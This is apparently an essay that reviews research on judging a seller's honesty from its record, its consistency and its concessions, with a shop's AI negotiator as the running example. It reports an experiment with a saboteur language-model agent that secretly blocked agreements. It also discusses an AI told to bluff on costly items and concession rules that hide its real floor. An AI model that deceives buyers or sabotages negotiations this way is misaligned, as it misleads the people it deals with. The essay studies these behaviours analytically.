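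After twenty true statements about cheap items, the counting rule puts the probability that the seller's next statement is true at 21/22, or about 0.95. That is too low if the statement is about a bell, because everyone tells the truth about bells, and too high if it is about a bicycle, where the right figure is 0.9. The error for bicycles grows as the record of cheap items gets longer. Weighting statements by value makes the buyer more cautious but doesn't solve the problem. If each cheap item counts for a tenth of a bicycle, the twenty statements add up to only two, and the rule gives 3/4, which is too low for a bicycle.

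Suppose instead that opportunists lie half the time about cheap items too. An opportunist would then have a 1 in 32 chance of making five true statements in a row. After five true statements, the odds against the seller being an opportunist rise from 9 to 1 to 288 to 1, and the chance that the seller is one falls from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The buyer learns much more from these five statements than from the twenty in the other case, which told her nothing about the seller.

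A seller's consistency is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest seller would have behaved differently in the cases the buyer has observed. Likewise, if a shop has asked 500 every time for a year, that is no evidence of fairness if a greedy shop would have done the same.

The buyer should look for times when honesty cost the seller money. If the AI calls 480 its final price and then lets a customer leave rather than accept 470, that is some evidence it meant what it said, because a bluffing shop would often have taken the 470. But a bluffing shop might also let one customer go to convince the next that its final prices are real.

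### Building a reputation and spending it

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out when that kind of sacrifice is worthwhile. In their model, a firm faces a series of possible rivals. Each rival decides whether to enter the firm's market. If it enters, the firm either fights, which costs both of them money, or gives way. An ordinary firm would rather give way than fight, but it much prefers that the rival stay out.

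If everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, fighting deters no one. The firm won't fight the last rival, because there is no later rival to deter, so the last rival enters whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last one, and the same argument applies to each earlier rival, so every rival enters and the firm never fights.

This changes completely if rivals see even a small chance that the firm is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting. An ordinary firm, which Kreps and Wilson call "weak", will now fight early rivals to pass for a strong one. Even if the chance of a strong firm is only one in a thousand, rivals stay out as long as there are more than ten rounds to go. At that stage both kinds of firm would fight, so rivals would learn nothing from a fight about which kind they faced. They stay out because they expect a fight, even though they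 still think the firm is almost certainly weak.

Fights become informative only towards the end, when a weak firm no longer always finds it worthwhile to imitate a strong one. Suppose three rivals are left, the firm has a 10 percent chance of being strong, and a rival gains as much from being let in as it would lose in a fight. A strong firm always fights, but a weak one now fights only one time in three, so a fight raises the chance that the firm is strong from 10 to 25 percent. When the last rival enters, a weak firm gives way.

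A shop whose AI refuses every discount could be doing the same thing. The shop may be unable to lower its prices, or it may be giving up a few sales so that later customers stop asking. Kreps and Wilson also report a point by the economist Paul Milgrom that matters more for software with thousands of customers. A firm may keep fighting even when every rival knows it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. So the bicycle buyer may be certain that the AI could accept 450 and still not get that price.

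The reputation in this model is for toughness, but the same reasoning applies to truthfulness. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses situations in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge reliability only from actions. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that trust.

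Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game of this kind. In each of 20 periods, a sender told a receiver which of two equally likely states was true. The receiver chose a number to show how much he believed the message, then found out whether it was true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was further from the truth. Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time on average.

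About 28 percent of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, about twice the 14 percent expected if everyone were fully rational. These senders earned more than the others. Most receivers who had seen no lie were no more cautious in the period that mattered most.

Ettinger and Jehiel argue that most receivers calculated correctly but took "lies half the time" to mean half the time in every period, so they treated truths that were easy to tell as if they were hard to tell. On that assumption, four true messages raise the chance that the sender is a machine from 20 to 80 percent, which leaves only a 10 percent chance that the fifth message is false. In the model that Ettinger and Jehiel fitted to their results, the actual chance is 50 percent.

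Telling receivers what the human senders wanted made little difference the first two times they played, although some learned later. In an earlier draft of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel describe a version that stopped right after the important period. Only 5 percent of human senders used the deceptive tactic in that version, although in theory stopping there shouldn't affect the results. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

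The experiment is evidence about how people read a record, but it wasn't a negotiation. Its senders wanted only to mislead, while a shop wants to make a sale. Its machines were also the honest ones, so a spotless record was a reason to think the sender was a machine. A buyer would have no good reason to carry that association over to a shop's AI.

### Keeping one's word and keeping one's price

A seller can also build a reputation for honesty without always doing the same thing. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, model a firm that announces each day what it will do. Customers can't see the firm's costs, but they can see whether it has kept its word in the past. An honest firm may announce whatever it likes, as long as it follows through.

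In their example, good quality is cheap to produce on some days and expensive on others. A firm known for always supplying good quality must supply it at a loss on the expensive days, while a firm known for honesty can announce poor quality on those days and lose nothing. If good quality is cheap to produce on three days in four, a patient firm with a reputation for quality may earn as little as 0.5 a day on average, while one with a reputation for honesty can earn close to 0.75.

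This works only if customers believe the firm sometimes has no choice about what it supplies. If they think it always has a choice, they may treat every promise of good quality as a trick, and even an honest firm may then find it safer to promise poor quality. The shop whose AI states its true lowest price each morning is in a similar position. Only customers who compare its prices with its statements will notice that it is reliable, and they would need some way to check the stated limits.

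People judging an AI negotiator also need to see its whole record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) analyses a seller who can erase bad actions at low cost before customers see them. A long good record still suggests to customers that the seller is honest. But the probability that the seller supplies high quality falls as the record grows, because an opportunistic seller gains less from each further good entry and has more reason to cheat and delete the evidence. A shop that chooses which of its AI's past deals to publish could hide bad ones in the same way.

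### When the shop can change the AI

Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody in the marketplace can change identity. They mention that someone could otherwise take a new name and start again with a clean record. A shop's AI presents the opposite problem, because its name and record can stay the same while the shop rewrites its instructions or replaces the model.

In the earlier example, five true statements cut the chance that the seller was an opportunist from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. If the shop has since replaced its AI with one that is as likely to be dishonest as any other, the chance is back at 10 percent. A buyer who thinks it equally likely that the shop has or hasn't done this should put the chance at about 5 percent, which means she has lost most of what she learned from the record even though the record is still as good as it was.

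Forgetting old evidence helps only after the AI has made a false statement. Suppose the AI makes 25 true statements, and then the shop changes its instructions so that every later statement is false. Without forgetting, the counting rule's estimate falls below one half after 26 false statements. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls below one half after seven. Neither version predicts the first false statement, which may be the one about the bicycle.

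The shop could also tell the AI from the start to be accurate about anything under 100 and to bluff above that. This single instruction would make the AI act like the opportunist in the earlier example, even if it didn't plan a betrayal or remember its previous customers.

It therefore makes more sense to treat the reputation as the shop's. The shop loses future sales if customers discover the lie, so the buyer may learn more from the shop's reasons for keeping the AI honest than from the AI's own history. In one way, though, other customers' records are more useful with an AI than with human salespeople, who may have quite different habits from one another. Customers who dealt with the same model under the same instructions have been testing the same thing.

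### AI negotiators that kept trust scores

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI negotiators could learn from each other's records. Every negotiator was a language model and the study had no human participants, so the results can't show how a person would judge an AI's record or act on that judgement.

Five agents, representing organisations such as a company and a transport authority, negotiated over a project. Four were honest, and the fifth was a saboteur that secretly wanted no agreement. The project had five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals, of which between seven and ten were acceptable to all four honest agents. A deal needed four of the five votes, with the proposer counting as one. The same five agents negotiated 20 different projects in a row, with up to 15 rounds for each, and the experimenters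 ran the whole series ten times in each condition.

After every project, the agents gave each other trust scores between 0 and 1, using one of three methods:

- With the beta rule, the model counted good and bad conduct, and ordinary code worked out the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Accepting an offer that met one's own stated conditions counted as good. Demanding an option and then rejecting it without explanation once somebody offered it counted as bad. Merely being firm did not.
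- With the rubric, the model combined five measures of obstruction, such as how often an agent's vote sank a deal that failed narrowly, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- With free-form scoring, the model chose its own criteria.

In the rubric and free-form methods, the new score was 70 percent the old score and 30 percent the latest assessment.

The scores were good for identifying the saboteur. By the fifth project, honest agents in the groups with two hard bargainers gave it the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. Under the beta rule, its score stayed close to the neutral 0.5, while the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur stood out more because it failed to build up a good record than because it was caught in contradictions.

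When the models chose their own criteria, they reported relying mostly on whether an agent was consistent with its stated priorities and willing to compromise. Together, these two criteria made up about three quarters of the weight for the two main models. However, the criteria a model reports may not be the ones that determined its scores.

The table gives the percentage of projects that ended in agreement, with 95 percent confidence intervals, for Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two models that Sarker and colleagues concentrate on. Each group had one or two hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum, and the rest were honest agents, which settled more readily. Some agents received only their trust scores, while others also got advice on using them when proposing and voting. For comparison, some had no scores, and some got the advice with every score fixed at 0.5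 or drawn at random.

| Condition | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 ± 6.8 | 45.5 ± 9.9 | 47.0 ± 7.2 | 36.5 ± 7.4 |
| Scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 36.5 ± 11.2 | 49.0 ± 6.7 | 41.5 ± 6.5 | 31.0 ± 7.1 |
| Random scores, with advice | 46.5 ± 8.4 | 55.5 ± 9.5 | 46.5 ± 6.1 | 33.5 ± 8.6 |
| Beta rule, scores only | 45.5 ± 7.6 | 35.5 ± 4.9 | 53.0 ± 11.6 | 45.0 ± 7.9 |
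| Beta rule, with advice | 50.5 ± 8.7 | 68.5 ± 8.3 | 50.5 ± 5.5 | 46.0 ± 8.1 |
| Rubric, scores only | 41.0 ± 10.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 48.5 ± 10.4 | 43.0 ± 7.8 |
| Rubric, with advice | 52.0 ± 4.2 | 58.0 ± 8.1 | 45.0 ± 8.4 | 42.5 ± 10.0 |
| Free-form, scores only | 46.5 ± 9.8 | 45.0 ± 4.8 | 47.0 ± 4.8 | 48.5 ± 8.6 |
| Free-form, with advice | 53.5 ± 7.2 | 68.5 ± 7.0 | 47.0 ± 9.6 | 52.5 ± 5.7 |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. Scores with advice raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 points compared with no scores, but didn't significantly change Gemini's in the groups with two hard bargainers. Gemini's free-form scores were among the most accurate, so inaccuracy doesn't explain this result.

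Many of the failed deals fell one vote short. Two rejections were enough to block a deal. The saboteur usually cast one, and a hard bargainer holding out for better terms cast the other, often even though it trusted the agent that made the proposal. One such agent turned down a deal worth 77 points to it because it hoped for 92. The agents that cast these deciding votes had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that its certain rejection made their own vote decisive.

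Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the difference between a model's agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores under any instructions. The gap measures the loss from using trust poorly. Nobody can try every instruction, so they measured a minimum for the gap by giving advised agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, this raised Grok's agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method, although the scores were no better. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini mostly ignored its trust scores when it cast a deciding rejection, even with the advice.

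A better estimate may not help the bicycle buyer either. Suppose the AI calls 480 its final price, and she can either accept or hold out for 450. The bicycle is worth 520 to her, so accepting gains her 40. Holding out gains her 70 if the AI is bluffing and nothing if it isn't, so she should hold out only if the chance that the claim is true is below 43 percent. If careful study of the record moves her estimate from 83 to 91 percent, she still pays 480, because both estimates are above 43 percent.

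## Do people trust a steady machine more than a variable one?

A record like seller A's makes the next price easy to predict but shows little about whether that price will be fair. People may trust a steady machine more than such a record justifies. The usual evidence comes from experiments on factory controls, and later work on forecasters, advisers and chatbots partly contradicts it. None of these experiments used a machine that made offers, so they apply to bargaining only by analogy.

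### A pump with two kinds of fault

Lee and See claim that a small unpredictable fault can hurt trust more than a large constant one. They base this on Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) and a 2000 study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh.

Muir and Moray's participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sent raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve sorted it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went out as product, cooler milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Participants controlled the heating by hand, but could either set the pump's rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

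The pump can have a control fault, which makes it run at the wrong rate, or a display fault, which makes the screen show the wrong rate. Either fault can be constant or variable. A different Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant with constant and variable faults for her University of Tsukuba doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Her constant control fault made the pump run 10 percent faster than the operator asked, and her variable one added a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the operator asks for 20 litres a second, the pump always delivers 22 with the constant fault and usually delivers between 19.2 and 20.8 with the variable one.

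The constant error is much larger, but the operator can correct for it by asking for 18.2 litres to get 20. She can't correct for the random error by changing her request. Lee and See's explanation for the result is that trust can develop despite a systematic fault once people have a strategy for handling it. They also cite work in which people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance.

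According to Lee's summary, operators in Muir and Moray's study trusted an accurate pump most, one with a constant error less, and one with a variable error least. The order was the same for display faults. Trust also grew over repeated runs when the pump was accurate or its error was constant, but not when its error varied.

A shop's AI could have a constant "error" too. If it always opens 50 above the price it will finally accept, a buyer who knows this can subtract 50 from the opening price to work out the final one. But to discover the gap, she needs to know how earlier negotiations ended as well as their opening prices.

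### Which finding failed to replicate

Muir and Moray also tested a theory about how trust develops. It distinguishes *predictability* (the machine acts consistently), *dependability* (people can count on the machine as a whole) and *faith* (they expect it to cope with situations they haven't seen). Research on close relationships suggested that trust would be based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith first and predictability last.

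In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found neither order. Ratings of dependability predicted overall trust best throughout. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two experiments in which dependability was again the best predictor. These closely match the two pasteuriser experiments in Lee's thesis and may well use the same data, so they shouldn't be counted as further independent failures to replicate.

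In its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*, FORRT's online atlas of replications marks the 2021 replication as "failed". The replication did not reproduce the order of the three stages, but readers could easily take the label to mean that the finding about constant and variable faults had failed too.

Even that failure may partly reflect the questionnaire. In Lee's version, the dependability question was how far people could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall question was how far they trusted the pump. These questions are nearly the same, so it isn't surprising that the answers matched. The predictability question, which was whether people could predict the pump from moment to moment, is closer to what a steady record of offers shows. Answers to it also correlated with trust, but less strongly.

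### Constant and variable faults, tested again

Lee retested the difference between constant and variable faults in two experiments that combined three kinds of control with three kinds of display. The first had 12 male students and the second had 12 engineering students, half of them women. Some participants let the plant crash, which left data from nine people in the first experiment and ten in the second. The table gives their average overall trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

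| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate control | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Constant control error | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Variable control error | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Accurate display | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Constant display error | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Variable display error | 74.9 | 74.7 |

The display results follow Muir and Moray's order, although for overall trust only the gap between the accurate and the variable display was statistically clear. The second experiment supports that order more strongly. People's average trust rating for the display itself was 75 when it was accurate, 73 when it had a constant error and 60 when the error varied. A variable display also made them trust the pump's control less, even though the display doesn't affect how the pump runs.

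The control results point the other way. People trusted a pump with a small random error as much as an accurate one, and rated their trust in the pump with the large constant error 4 to 6 points lower. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that a small variable error reduces trust more than a large constant one. The constant error also did more harm to production. In the first experiment, about 91 percent of the milk was properly pasteurised with the constant control error, compared with about 95 percent otherwise. In the second, the figures were 84 and 89 percent.

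Lee concludes that the type of fault has a fairly small effect on trust in this kind of task. This describes the control faults reasonably well but understates the display results. The thesis's driving-simulator experiment on types of failure compared known limitations of the car with malfunctions, so it doesn't address steadiness. None of these results is very secure, because each pasteuriser experiment had only nine or ten people (Muir and Moray had six).

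The results for the control faults may have differed because the operators never worked out what was wrong, so they couldn't correct for it. In the first experiment, nine of the 12 said they knew there were errors, but they couldn't say how the errors differed. Lee notes that her pump ran at 20 litres a second by default, while a published picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10 percent error is 8 litres at that rate and only 2 at hers, so the original operators may have found it easier to spot.

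If so, the operators' trust in the constantly wrong display needs another explanation. They may have trusted it because they hadn't noticed the error. A display that always reads 10 percent too high looks like one that works, while a jittery display is visibly faulty. The bicycle buyer could miss a steady overcharge in the same way.

### Why someone might prefer an erratic forecaster

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*. Other things being equal, people preferred a method whose performance varied more. They were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome it predicted was less predictable.

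Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose two forecasters estimate what bicycles will sell for. One is always wrong by 20, and the other is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, so both are wrong by 20 on average. If a person's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the steady forecaster causes annoyance of 4.5 each time (√20), while the erratic one averages 3.2 (half of √40). That person will prefer the erratic forecaster because it has a chance of being perfect.

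This is consistent with the reasoning about the pump, because steadiness is most useful when it makes an error correctable. If the steady forecaster's estimates were always 20 too high, she could subtract 20 and be right every time. But it is reliably wrong by an amount she can't know, in either direction, so its steadiness doesn't help her correct its estimates.

A buyer who mainly wants a bargain might similarly choose seller B for the chance of another price like 440, even if she didn't trust that seller.

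### When steady advice looks biased

Steadiness can also make people suspicious. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, argue that people suspect experts of having an agenda if their advice never changes, but think those experts don't know much if it does.

The model is a guessing game about whether a pot is blue or red. A blue pot holds three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot holds three red and two blue. The pot stays the same for the whole game. In each round an adviser draws three balls, putting each one back, and then tells a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser names a colour and doesn't learn until the end of the game whether she was right. The adviser may be unbiased or biased, and she doesn't know which. An unbiased adviser earns money when she guesses correctly, while a biased one earns money whenever she names his favourite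 colour, whatever the pot.

Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased, a quarter favour blue and a quarter favour red. In theory, a biased adviser always names the colour he favours. An unbiased one names whichever colour he has drawn more often so far, and we can assume that he repeats his last hint after a tie. An adviser who favours blue is then certain to say "blue" five times in a row, while an unbiased one has about a 31 percent chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, after five "blue" hints in a row, the chance that the adviser is unbiased falls from 50 to 38 percent.

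But the chance that the pot is blue has risen from 57 percent after the first hint to 63 percent after the fifth. The guesser should therefore trust the *adviser* less and the *hint* more.

If he instead says "red" and then "blue", he must be unbiased, because biased advisers never switch. He must also have drawn exactly four blue balls and two red ones, since no other draw would make him switch in the second round. The chance of a blue pot is then 69 percent, compared with 59 percent after two hints of "blue", so the revised advice is better in this case.

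Kamijo and colleagues prove that a guesser with no other information should always follow the adviser's hint, because the hint is informative as long as the adviser might be unbiased. She faces a dilemma only when she can also draw balls herself. If the adviser has said "blue" five times but she has drawn four red balls and one blue, the chance that the pot is blue is only 33 percent, so she should guess red. Her own draws can also outweigh a revised hint, because an unbiased adviser changes his mind only when his evidence is nearly balanced.

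### What the guessers did

Kamijo and colleagues had 262 people at Waseda University in Tokyo play this game online, with about 20 guessers in each version. Guessers with no balls of their own should have followed every hint, but they followed only about three quarters when the adviser was a person who might be biased.

Revised advice cut the odds of following a hint by 57 percent, so someone who would otherwise follow 80 percent of hints would follow 63 percent. Each further repetition of the same hint cut the odds by about 22 percent, so by the fifth identical hint the odds had fallen slightly more than they did after a revision. When guessers knew that the human adviser was unbiased, revisions still made them less likely to follow a hint, but repetition didn't. This supports the idea that people take repetition as a sign of bias.

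After the game, guessers also estimated the chance that their adviser had been unbiased. Each time the adviser changed its hint, this estimate rose by about 1.5 percentage points. So people saw a changeable adviser as more honest, but still followed the changed advice less.

Their caution about revisions was more sensible than the theory implies. About 90 percent of the time, unbiased human advisers named the majority colour among their latest three balls and ignored earlier draws. When an adviser does this, "red" followed by "blue" cancels out, and the chance of a blue pot is 50 percent rather than 69. Kamijo and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify the reaction to repetition, because five hints of "blue" from such an adviser would still be good evidence for blue.

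In some versions, the adviser was a computer program, and the guessers knew the rules it followed. They seemed to follow its hints about 6 percentage points more often than a person's, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference. Repetition barely put them off. Kamijo and colleagues write that resistance to both repetition and revision "effectively disappears" with a program, but their estimates don't quite support this for revision. When the program might be biased, a revision cut the odds of following it by about 53 percent, nearly the same as for a person. When it was certainly unbiased, the estimated drop was smaller, but too imprecise to rule out one just as large.

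The games with people and programs also differed in other ways, which makes them harder to compare. Games with a possibly biased program lasted 20 rounds, twice as long as those with a possibly biased person. Guessers also knew that the program accidentally named the wrong colour 10 percent of the time, so a sudden change could be a mistake, but they had no such description of how human advisers behaved. Someone who knows exactly how a program works may treat its repetition differently from someone facing a shop's AI with hidden instructions.

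Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could help restore trust, but programs had their clearest advantage among biased advisers. People followed a biased adviser's hints about 15 percentage points more often when the adviser was a program. A biased program names its colour regardless of the evidence, so following it more often is not much of an improvement. The shop's AI is more like the biased program than the unbiased one, except that the buyer already knows it represents the shop.

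Some guessers could draw one ball of their own each round. Whether a hint agreed with the balls they had seen mattered far more to them than whether the adviser had repeated or changed it. They also seemed better at rejecting wrong hints. A buyer who has prices from two other shops may likewise, and rightly, care less about how steady the AI's price has been.

### Ten answers to the same question

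Language models can give different answers to the same question because they choose their words partly at random. A chatbot normally shows only one answer, which hides this variation. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested what happens when people can see it.

The experimenters showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each person considered one question in three conditions: with a single answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers whose similarities were marked in colour. The experimenters asked participants to imagine that they had asked the model the question ten separate times. After each condition, participants rated their workload, how human the model seemed, and their trust in it, including its reliability and technical competence.

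None of the ratings differed significantly. With 19 people spread over four questions, the experiment could only have detected very large effects, so the result is weak evidence on whether visible variation changes trust. The interviews are more informative about what people look for. Several of those who asked who invented the light bulb took agreement between the answers as a sign that the model was reliable. One person said that disagreement would lower their trust when the question was about something rare, but also thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew.

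Agreement among the answers was a poor guide on another question, which asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family, so she can't have one. The answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in hers and has a brother. Yet eight of the ten answers on screen began by naming Keira, and two of those then contradicted themselves by pointing to Clarissa. These contradictions were the best clue that the majority answer was wrong.

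Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested clues of this kind with 308 people answering factual questions. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the explanation contained inconsistencies, they relied less on wrong answers. Providing sources had a similar benefit. This is better evidence than the smaller study provided that people notice inconsistency and can use it well, at least within a single answer. However, the study measured reliance on answers that could be correct or incorrect, which a price cannot be.

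### Offers can vary for good reasons

If ten answers name different people as the inventor of the light bulb, at least some must be wrong or incomplete. If a pump delivers 19 litres and then 21 when the operator asked for 20 both times, it is faulty. In both cases the correct result stays the same, so variation is evidence of error. But ten different prices for a bicycle could all be sensible, because the buyers may have made different counteroffers or the shop's costs may have changed.

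Suppose an AI seller always concedes half as much as the buyer just did. When she raises her offer by 30, it lowers its price by 15. When she then adds 4, it comes down by 2, and when she adds nothing, it doesn't move. Its concessions of 15, 2 and 0 look erratic on their own, although the rule behind them never changes. It is fairly easy for her to compare its responses to similar offers within her own negotiation, but much harder to do this with a list of prices other customers paid, because she doesn't know what they offered.

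People who judge an AI negotiator the way they judge pumps and chatbots might therefore distrust it for responding to them. They might also trust it more if it repeats itself, as people did when they saw several similar answers about the light bulb. No experiment has tested this with offers, and the guessing game suggests that repetition could just as well make people suspicious.

Some variation in an AI's offers will be random, as it was in GPT-4's answers. A plant operator has to accept every error a pump makes, but a buyer can ask twice and keep the better price if the shop lets her start over. If seller B picks one of its five earlier prices at random each time, asking twice would lower the average price she can get from 500 to 476. Doing the same with seller A would save her less than 1. She can benefit from B's variation without trusting B, as long as it honours the lower price.

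## How do people read the size and order of concessions?

Offers are supposed to change during a negotiation, and the buyer has to decide what the changes mean. If the shop's AI lowers its price from 500 to 475 and then to 462, she may think it is close to its lowest price, is stingy, or doesn't much want to sell.

Researchers have run experiments on how people read concessions since the 1960s, mostly with human opponents or with scripted ones that participants believed were human. The results apply only by analogy to an opponent that people know is an AI.

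### When the steps get smaller

Suppose a seller asks 1,500, then 1,210, 1,180 and 1,170. The steps are 290, 30 and 10, so the last is a third of the one before. If the steps keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining steps add up to 5 and the price never falls below 1,165. A seller who came down by 110 each time would also reach 1,170, but the obvious guess for the next price would be 1,060.

In *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations*, Tey, Schaerer and colleagues (2021) ran seven studies with 2,311 participants to test whether people reason this way. People who received shrinking concessions made less ambitious counteroffers, and in one study they also ended up with worse deals. The pattern changed what they expected the next offers to be, so they estimated the other side's reservation price as too close to its current offer.

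In one study, MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat with a bot playing a landlord called Casey, who was asking $1,500 a month. INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, the researchers' own account in a business school magazine, doesn't say whether the students knew Casey was a bot. With some students, Casey came down in equal steps, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200. With others, Casey came down in shrinking steps, to $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. Both groups therefore faced the same price when they made their last offer. Those offers averaged $811 after equal steps and $879 after shrinking ones.

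The negotiation ended early if a student offered more than Casey's next price. The shrinking series had lower prices in the first two rounds, so this rule probably removed more of the generous bidders from that group, and the real effect may be slightly larger than $68.

In another study, executive MBA students negotiated a signing bonus with each other by email. Some recruiters raised their offer of $20,000 by $2,000, then $750, then $250, while others went straight to $23,000. Candidates' final demands averaged $23,650 after the shrinking steps and $28,161 after the single jump. Candidates who got the whole $3,000 at once may also have had fewer rounds in which to lower their demands, which could explain part of the gap.

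The effect depends on how fast the concessions shrink. When participants in another study haggled over a $1,500 laptop with a different bot, "Alex", their last offers averaged $909 after equal concessions. They averaged $957 when the concessions shrank slowly, $975 when they shrank at a moderate pace, and $937 when one huge concession came before tiny ones. Tey and colleagues suggest that the steepest pattern makes the opening price look like a fluke and the small concessions look manipulative.

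### The same series from a seller with plenty of room

According to INSEAD Knowledge, shrinking concessions suggest a bottom line "whether this is real or not". A shop could produce them with a one-line instruction to cover half the remaining distance to a chosen figure in each round. If the figure is 450, the AI's prices might be 500, 475, 462.50 and 456.25. A shop whose true floor is 450 could use this rule honestly. The shop in the running example would sell for 380, but if it sets the figure at 450, its AI will make the same offers, so the buyer can't tell from them which shop she is dealing with.

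Buyers may still be right to infer that a human seller whose concessions are shrinking is near their lowest price, since few sellers seem to shrink concessions on purpose. Tey and colleagues asked 150 experienced professionals what series of offers they would make as a seller. Forty percent chose equal steps and only 6 percent chose shrinking ones. Many of the rest thought shrinking steps wouldn't work, or hadn't thought of them.

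How much a buyer can learn from shrinking concessions depends on how often sellers with room to spare also make them. For example, suppose half of all sellers are close to their limit, and 60 percent of those make shrinking concessions because they have no choice. If only 6 percent of the sellers with room to spare do the same, a buyer who sees the pattern can be 91 percent sure that the seller is near the limit. If 60 percent of them do, she can be only 50 percent sure, the same as before she saw the pattern.

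Software could easily raise that 6 percent. Tey and colleagues say that most negotiators don't like to plan their concessions, but a developer has to plan them only once for all customers, and business magazines now publish the advice to make them shrink. A buyer who learned to read concessions from human sellers would then overestimate the AI's reservation price, even though her reasoning was sound. Researchers have to measure the offers of actual language models to find out how they change from round to round.

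Thinking of a target price before the negotiation protected people from the effect. In *What's the Best Way to Give Ground in a Negotiation?* (2021), an article for managers, Tey and colleagues also advise sellers against the tactic where buyers can work out the bottom line from market prices. A buyer who aims for 430 because she has seen similar bicycles sell for that has a reason to keep bargaining at 456, regardless of the AI's last few concessions.

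### A firmer seller, and a less trustworthy one

These results concern what people believed about a limit, but an older experiment also measured something close to trust. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* (MacMurray and Lawler, 1986) had 84 people buy iron ore from a seller they believed was another participant in the next room, but the seller's first four concessions followed a fixed programme.

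The buyer started at $5 a ton and the seller at $12. In the tougher version, the seller gave up a total of $1 over the first four rounds. It conceded either 50 cents twice and then nothing, 25 cents every time, or nothing twice and then 50 cents twice. In the softer version, the steps were three times as large. From the fifth round on, the seller matched whatever the buyer conceded.

Buyers who saw the seller's concessions shrink gave up about 40 cents more in the first four rounds than other buyers did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the negotiation. After the fourth round, all buyers rated the seller on pairs of adjectives. Those who saw shrinking concessions rated the seller as firmer (6.0, compared with 4.5 for the other patterns) but less reasonable (4.5, compared with 5.4). The "reasonable" score combined five ratings, including how sincere, credible and trustworthy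 the seller seemed.

So the buyers conceded more, at least for a while, to a seller they rated lower on a score that included trustworthiness. How firm the seller seemed also predicted how much they conceded, but how reasonable it seemed made no clear difference.

Buyers rated the sellers just after the one with shrinking concessions had refused to move twice in a row and the one with growing concessions had moved twice, so they may have been judging the last two rounds rather than the pattern. They may also have conceded more early on to the seller with shrinking concessions because that seller had conceded early, and they were returning the favour. The paper's exact numbers need some caution because its text and table contradict each other on whether a tough or a soft start drew larger early concessions.

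### Giving back a quarter

A seller who concedes too little can also lose the sale. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023), 173 people in Germany negotiated by online chat to buy a factory. The seller was the experimenter following a script, though the buyers thought they were dealing with another participant.

The script set each of the seller's concessions as a share of what the buyer had just conceded. If the buyer raised her offer from 11 to 15 million euros, the seller came down by either the same 4 million or a quarter of that, 1 million. Mertes and colleagues call the smaller concession a "reduction" in value, meaning it was small compared with the buyer's, though not necessarily smaller than the seller's previous one. There were six rounds. The table gives the share of negotiations that failed and buyers'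 average ratings after the second, fourth and sixth rounds.

| Seller's concessions | Ended without a deal | Belief that the seller didn't want a deal (1 to 7) | Anger (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the buyer's every time | 14.0% | 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 |
| A quarter of the buyer's every time | 68.2% | 3.8, 4.3, 4.3 | 2.0, 2.4, 2.5 |
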